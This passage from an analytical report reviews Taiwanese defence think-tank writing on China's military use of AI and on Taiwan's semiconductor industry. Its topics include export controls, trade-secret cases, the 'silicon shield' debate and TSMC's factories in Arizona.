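The institute held its conference and arms fair again on 14–16 May 2026, with more than 550 exhibitors and 50,000 visitors. For the first time, the organisers gave AI and large models their own exhibition area. Wang's June article describes a model from CETC's 28th research institute that recognises and labels targets, and a system that suggests tactics to mixed formations of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Yuanting advertised software that could produce several battle plans within seconds.

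Embodied AI worried Wang most. A drone that depends on headquarters becomes useless once jamming cuts the link. The PLA therefore wants machines with enough onboard computing power to navigate, divide up targets and attack together on their own. Wang suggested that such machines could fight on ground that Taiwan's defenders now treat as a natural barrier, for example by landing below coastal cliffs.

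Still, exhibitors at a fair show what they hope to sell, and their systems don't face jamming there. Wang herself expects it to be some time before Chinese troops receive these systems. She makes too much, though, of the organisers' failure to publish a news report on the forum about AI for command and control. She thinks they may have been hiding the PLA's plans, but they had advertised the forum and its topics in advance, and the missing report could have a more ordinary explanation.

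The evidence is firmer for one of the fair's co-organisers, CETC's 28th institute. Under its other name, the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering, it won five of the contracts in CSET's data, including one worth $5.1 million. The fair therefore did involve an organisation that the PLA pays for AI, but that organisation is a state laboratory that would have sold to the PLA without any fusion policy.

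### A follower that can still be dangerous

In her 2025 chapter, Wang concluded that China would remain a follower in AI in the short to medium term because of American restrictions and China's inability to make advanced AI chips. She considers DeepSeek's improvement of an existing kind of product quite different from inventing a new one, and she doubted that China could overtake the United States in basic research. She had sounded less sure in a 2023 INDSR chapter, which reported a view that Chinese AI might already be ahead.

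Tzeng's account of DeepSeek would support her. He repeated a Taiwanese AI researcher's claim that the company trained R1 partly on the output of OpenAI's ChatGPT, a shortcut known as distillation. But the claim comes from a Facebook post, and DeepSeek says R1 learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for correct answers.

The Pentagon thought Beijing had been catching up in generative AI, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). In late 2026 China is still slightly behind. The strongest public models are American, and the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leaders by some months. This fits Wang's forecast for finished products, but it doesn't settle her point about basic research, which model rankings don't measure.

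A lag of some months hardly matters to the PLA. Even the faster type of Huiyan grant allows one to three years to get a technology into equipment, so slow adoption would hurt the PLA more than a slightly weaker model. This supports Wang's other main conclusion, that China can quickly increase the threat to Taiwan and its neighbours by applying AI fast, without leading in research. She admits, however, that outsiders can't tell how far the PLA has got.

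There is better evidence that Chinese commercial technology can be useful in war. On 8 May 2026 the United States sanctioned three Chinese satellite and mapping companies. Liu Ling-tuan (劉翎端) reports that they had supplied images to Iran's military or published pictures of American forces during the fighting with Iran, which exposed those forces to attack.

Wang also sees obstacles to fusion inside China, though she raises them mostly as questions for later research. Huge, territorial state arms groups may work badly with small start-ups that learn by trial and error. Military data is secret, and private companies can't easily obtain, store or label it. She asks whether models trained on such a narrow supply of data would hallucinate more often. These doubts are hard to reconcile with her statement earlier in the chapter that China would have no great difficulty developing military AI.

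The data problem seems the more serious of the two, but it affects only certain kinds of work. Charles Wang and Hung Ming-te (洪銘德) describe an atlas of seabed sediments that Chinese government geologists published in April 2026, after 20 years of surveys at more than 20,000 sites. Sediment affects how sound travels under water, so the same measurements can help the navy hide its own submarines and find other countries'. The geologists could collect these data without access to military secrets, but a company that wants to train a command system needs records of exercises, sensors and weapons that only the PLA can provide.

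## Taiwan's chip industry in the US–China competition

Nvidia designs the AI processors that Washington and Beijing have been restricting, but TSMC makes them, mostly in Taiwan. INDSR authors have described Taiwan's chip industry as a source of leverage, a target for Chinese recruiters and thieves, and a business exposed to American rules. A fourth claim, that other countries will care about Taiwan's security because they need its chips, is the best known, but INDSR authors have written the least about it.

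### Su Tzu-yun on the trade war

All four ideas appear, at least in outline, in *美中戰略與經濟的矛盾*, a chapter on the trade war that Su Tzu-yun (蘇紫雲) wrote around November 2019. Su listed Taiwan's bargaining strengths beside those of the United States and China. Taiwan held part of the key supply chain, and its high-tech manufacturers were moving back home. He gave the modest example of Taiwanese surveillance camera makers, which could take over the customers of Chinese brands under American sanctions.

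Su was more worried about TSMC, which was supplying Huawei and running a 16-nanometre plant in Nanjing while also making military chips for the West, including programmable chips for the F-35 fighter. He doubted that TSMC could keep supplying Huawei, and it did stop in September 2020, after Washington tightened its export controls.

Su also noticed that American dependence on TSMC was making some Americans uneasy. Diane Bryant, a former Intel executive, asked what would happen to the company if China moved against Taiwan. Lisa Porter, a senior Pentagon research official, wanted the United States to rebuild its own chipmaking. Su expected a crisis of trust and recommended that Taiwan guard sensitive technology better. That might reassure customers about leaks, but it would not address Bryant's fear of an invasion.

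### Engineers and trade secrets

In the 2022 paper on China's shortage of chip workers, Fang reported that Chinese companies had hired away about 3,000 Taiwanese chip engineers since 2015, or 10 per cent of Taiwan's total. Fang cites an Epoch Times article for the figure, which comes from an unnamed 2019 survey. The percentage implies a total of only 30,000 engineers, so the survey presumably counted a narrower group, such as those in research and development. The figure doesn't show how many engineers later returned to Taiwan, and it isn't a measure of theft, since engineers can take their skills abroad without taking files.

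Taiwan has prosecuted 159 people since 2020 for spying for China, according to *Taiwan in the Hidden War* (Chen and Swanström, 2026). The volume, from the Stockholm think tank ISDP, includes chapters by INDSR's Wang Shiow-wen and Tzeng Yi-suo. The editors call Taiwan a "prime target" for foreign efforts to obtain technology, but they don't say how many of the prosecutions involved chips.

In August 2025 prosecutors announced the arrest of three current and former TSMC employees on suspicion of stealing secrets of its 2-nanometre process. Su responded by calling for a law to protect sensitive technology, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. He had complained in 2019 that Taiwan had little beyond its trade secrets law. Legislators partly addressed this in 2022 by making it a national security crime to steal core technology for foreign use. The TSMC case is poor evidence of Chinese theft, because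 the former employee at its centre had moved to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker.

### Doing business under American rules

In *The Recent Developments of US Chip Bans Against China*, the English version of a December 2022 Biweekly article, Lin Chia-yi (林佳宜) (2023) expected the October 2022 US controls to do Taiwan little immediate harm. Her reasoning came largely from Taiwan's economics ministry. American companies designed the restricted chips, which made up a very small share of output. If the designers altered a chip to comply, Taiwanese factories would make the new version. The factories might also gain some Chinese orders for older kinds of chip.

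She was gloomier about the long run. Half of Taiwan's exports to China were semiconductors, and she thought manufacturers would have to follow American rules and even make concessions on technology and staff.

Nvidia soon confirmed her point about redesign by making lower-performance chips for China. The hoped-for gain in older chips looks doubtful, since Chen and Swanström report that Taiwanese makers of these chips have struggled against Chinese competitors. Beijing's drive for self-reliance, which American controls have encouraged, caused that damage.

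In June 2023 INDSR put online Lin's comparative study, *美國對中晶片禁令下的東亞半導體現況*, which covers four East Asian economies.

| Economy | Position in the industry | What Lin expected |
|---|---|---|
| China | Largest market, with a third of world chip sales in 2021 | Ineffective countermeasures; delays to its AI and military goals |
| Taiwan | Leading foundry | Limited direct effects; a secure position |
| Japan | Strong in equipment and materials | Losses for equipment makers as Tokyo followed Washington |
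| South Korea | Leading memory maker, with about 40% of its chip exports going to China | Unavoidable losses |

Lin's section on Taiwan is the thinnest, because it mostly repeats the ministry's assurances from October 2022. South Korea's problem was more concrete, since Samsung and SK Hynix had factories in China and only a one-year exemption from the controls. Lin was right to stress the uncertainty. Washington made the exemption open-ended in October 2023, withdrew it in 2025 and then turned to annual approvals.

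She was too confident in her forecast for China. She wrote that if the controls kept working, they would set back China's chip technology by a generation, which she gave as "30 years or more" in her English abstract. Two months later, Huawei launched a phone with a 7-nanometre-class chip.

Lin's history of Japan's chip industry deserved more attention than she gave it. Japanese companies held about half of the world chip market in the 1980s. American manufacturers then persuaded their government to treat the Japanese companies as a security threat, and a 1986 agreement required Japan to open its market and cut its net exports to the United States. Lin dates the Japanese industry's rapid decline from that agreement. She didn't apply the example to Taiwan, but President Trump has since accused Taiwan of stealing America's chip business.

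Later in 2023, in a chapter for INDSR's regional security report, Lin criticised the United States for giving its partners little in return for the restrictions it asked them to accept. A company that took American subsidies could not expand production of chips below 28 nanometres in China for ten years. She expected the industry to split between a "red" supply chain centred on China and an American-led one, and doubted that trade patterns shaped by politics would last without painful adjustment.

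### Chips as a weapon against South Africa

In July 2025 South Africa downgraded Taiwan's representative office and removed it from the capital, Pretoria. Taiwan's foreign ministry considered restricting chip exports in response. In the INDSR Biweekly, Lin made the institute's clearest case for using chips as leverage. Lin argued that Taiwan has no formal military allies but can still deter governments from excluding it if it sells something they cannot replace. Other African countries might then hesitate to follow South Africa.

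South Africa is a poor target by her own figures. It bought only about 8.8 million rand (roughly $500,000) of chips directly from Taiwan in 2023. Most Taiwanese chips reach it inside European and American equipment. China is already its largest source of chips and could partly make up for a shortage of the mature chips its car industry needs. South Africa would have trouble finding a substitute only for advanced AI chips.

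Lin saw that an embargo could push South Africa closer to Beijing and make Taiwan appear to be punishing ordinary people. She recommended narrow limits on advanced chips, coordinated with the United States, Japan and Europe. She also wanted Taiwan to present itself as a reliable global supplier, which is hard to do while cutting off a customer over a diplomatic dispute. Taipei announced restrictions that September but suspended them within days, too soon to properly test the threat.

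### The "non-red" supply chain

According to Lin, the red supply chain grew quietly over decades of Taiwanese investment in China. A "non-red" chain would exclude Chinese suppliers. INDSR's Domingo Yang argued for one in June 2026 on TaiwanPlus, an English-language Taiwanese channel, after reports that Taipei might tighten controls on AI chips and servers bound for China. Yang favoured criminal penalties for smugglers, which he thought would end Taiwan's ambiguity about export controls and show Washington that Taiwan was sharing the burden of deterrence.

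Yang said TSMC could withstand stricter rules because mainland China's share of its sales had fallen from about 20 per cent in 2019 to around 7 per cent in 2025. Companies that build AI servers, such as Foxconn and Wistron, had more to lose. But he expected Beijing to make sales to China harder whatever Taipei did, as China cut its reliance on foreign suppliers. He therefore argued that Taiwanese companies should look to customers who want AI equipment free of Chinese coercion and ideological control.

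Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's H200 supports his argument about sales. Supplies, which he didn't discuss, are a bigger difficulty, because a chipmaker needs much longer to replace a Chinese metal than to give up a Chinese customer. Beijing began requiring export licences for germanium in 2023, and China's shipments of the metal to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026).

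### The silicon shield

Craig Addison, an Australian journalist, coined the term "silicon shield" around the turn of the century. He had Taiwan's whole computer hardware industry in mind rather than TSMC, as the researcher Jeremy Chiang explains in USIP's *‘Silicon Shield’*, a podcast from the United States Institute of Peace. The modern version, which ISDP's *The Silicon Shield Erosion* and the Taipei Times (2023) both describe, runs roughly as follows:

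1. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and nobody could replace them quickly.
2. A war would cut off the supply, either by wrecking the factories or by putting them in Beijing's hands.
3. China needs the chips for its own economy, so an invasion would hurt it.
4. The United States, Europe and Japan need them too, so they would be likelier to defend Taiwan.
5. Beijing understands this and holds back.

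The theory is not INDSR's own, and the institute's researchers seem to have published little on it or on TSMC's American factories. INDSR commissions opinion polls, including an online one run by National Chengchi University in June 2025, but few if any appear to cover either subject. Su's 2019 chapter comes closest to addressing them, and it offers evidence against the fourth premise, because Americans who worried about depending on TSMC wanted to make chips in the United States.

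Critics of the third premise doubt that chips would determine whether Beijing attacks. Chien-Huei Wu (吳建輝) of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, expects nationalism to drive any invasion, and Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that semiconductors would neither cause nor prevent an attack. Domino Theory's *Is the Silicon Shield Real* quotes both men. They may well be right about a leader who has already decided on war, but chips could have a small influence on one who is still undecided.

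Even so, the premise has weakened. American rules keep TSMC from making the most powerful AI chips for Chinese customers, and Yang's sales figures show how far its business there has shrunk. China has less to lose from attacking Taiwan when it can buy fewer chips there. Wu Jieh-min (吳介民), a sociologist at Academia Sinica, told the Taipei Times that a break in supply could hurt the United States and its allies more than China.

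He also said the factories might tempt Beijing to seize them. But captured plants would soon run short of the foreign software, machine parts and chemicals that advanced chipmaking requires, so Beijing would gain less than it hoped.

Julien Oeuillet, a journalist in Taiwan, disputes the fourth premise in the Taipei Times. He argues that Washington has wanted to keep Taiwan out of communist hands since 1945, long before TSMC existed, because of the island's location. He adds that talk of a shield makes Taiwan sound like a blackmailer. His main point is fair, but US policy has been less consistent than he suggests. In January 1950 President Truman said the United States would not intervene to defend Taiwan, and he changed course only when the Korean War broke out that June.

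The fourth premise also leaves open whether the United States would go to war over its interest in Taiwan's chips. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) takes the more cautious view that economic interdependence does not automatically produce reliable military commitments. American leaders could instead respond to a crisis with sanctions, or press Taiwan to make concessions that would protect the chip supply.

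### TSMC's American factories

If American dependence on Taiwanese chips protects Taiwan, making those chips in America should weaken that protection. TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona several times since 2020, to $165 billion. By May 2026, one of the six factories planned there was operating, reportedly with high yields.

Under a January 2026 trade agreement with the United States, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taipei promised another $250 billion in credit for them. Later that month Taiwan endorsed the Pax Silica Declaration, an American-led agreement on securing the AI supply chain, but it had not signed it by that spring. The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40 per cent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term. This target is separate from the idea of moving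 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip capacity to the United States, which Taiwanese officials have called impossible.

Pamela Kennedy of the Stimson Center thinks these ties could strengthen Taiwan's "silicon shield". About 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips still come from Taiwan, where designers, factories and packaging companies work close together. Factories in Arizona will need years to supply much of what America uses, and the AI race is already under way. Wu Jieh-min goes further, arguing that overseas factories extend Taiwan's influence by tying its security to that of other democracies. He calls this "Silicon Shield 2.0".

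Kennedy's argument is stronger for the next few years, because the United States would still import more than half of its advanced chips even if it met its target. But her argument depends on a delay that each new factory shortens. Wu's version depends on the host country feeling more obliged to Taiwan once the plant is on its own soil, and he gives little reason to expect that.

The Taiwanese public seems to distinguish between TSMC building factories abroad and transferring its newest technology. A February 2025 poll by the Foundation for the People found that 84.8 per cent opposed transferring TSMC's 2-nanometre process to the United States (Lu, 2025, *Majority in Taiwan opposes TSMC tech transfer to U.S.*). The foundation's chairman is Johnny Chiang, an opposition politician and deputy speaker of the legislature (Taipei Times, 2025). A different poll a few weeks later found support for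 TSMC's American investment (Taiwan News, 2025, *39% of Taiwanese expect US troop support if China invades*). The results are compatible, since people may be happy for TSMC to build abroad as long as its best process stays in Taiwan.

### Taiwan as a bargaining chip

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Before the meeting, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Xi wanted Trump to say he "opposed" Taiwanese independence, which would go further than the Biden administration's line that it did not support it. Chung Chih-tung (鍾志東) wrote in the Biweekly that Taiwan was widely seen as a bargaining chip in Trump's deal-making. Trump said that Taiwan never came up at the meeting. Chung argued that this was because the two sides were too far apart on the issue and Beijing didn't want to spoil the trade talks.

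Chung still expected a temporary setback for Taiwan. Trump and Xi planned to visit each other's countries in 2026, and he thought Washington would avoid irritating Beijing until then, for instance by holding back major arms sales or refusing to let President Lai Ching-te stop over in America. Washington had already suspended $400 million in military aid before Busan. His forecast on arms sales proved wrong within a month, when the State Department announced a package worth about $11 billion in December 2025.

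Chung argued that, over the longer term, Taiwan's standing in Washington depends on the state of US–China relations. The Korean War led the United States to sign a defence treaty with Taiwan in 1954. In 1979 the United States broke off diplomatic relations with Taipei to win Beijing's help against the Soviet Union. He concluded that Washington will not lightly give up Taiwan while its rivalry with China lasts.

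This argument does not depend on semiconductors. But the 1979 example shows how quickly American priorities can change, and Washington did not then depend on Taiwan for anything like today's chips. That dependence would make a similar bargain harder for Washington to make now. It would be less of an obstacle in a future thaw with Beijing if factories in Arizona were by then supplying many of the chips America needs.
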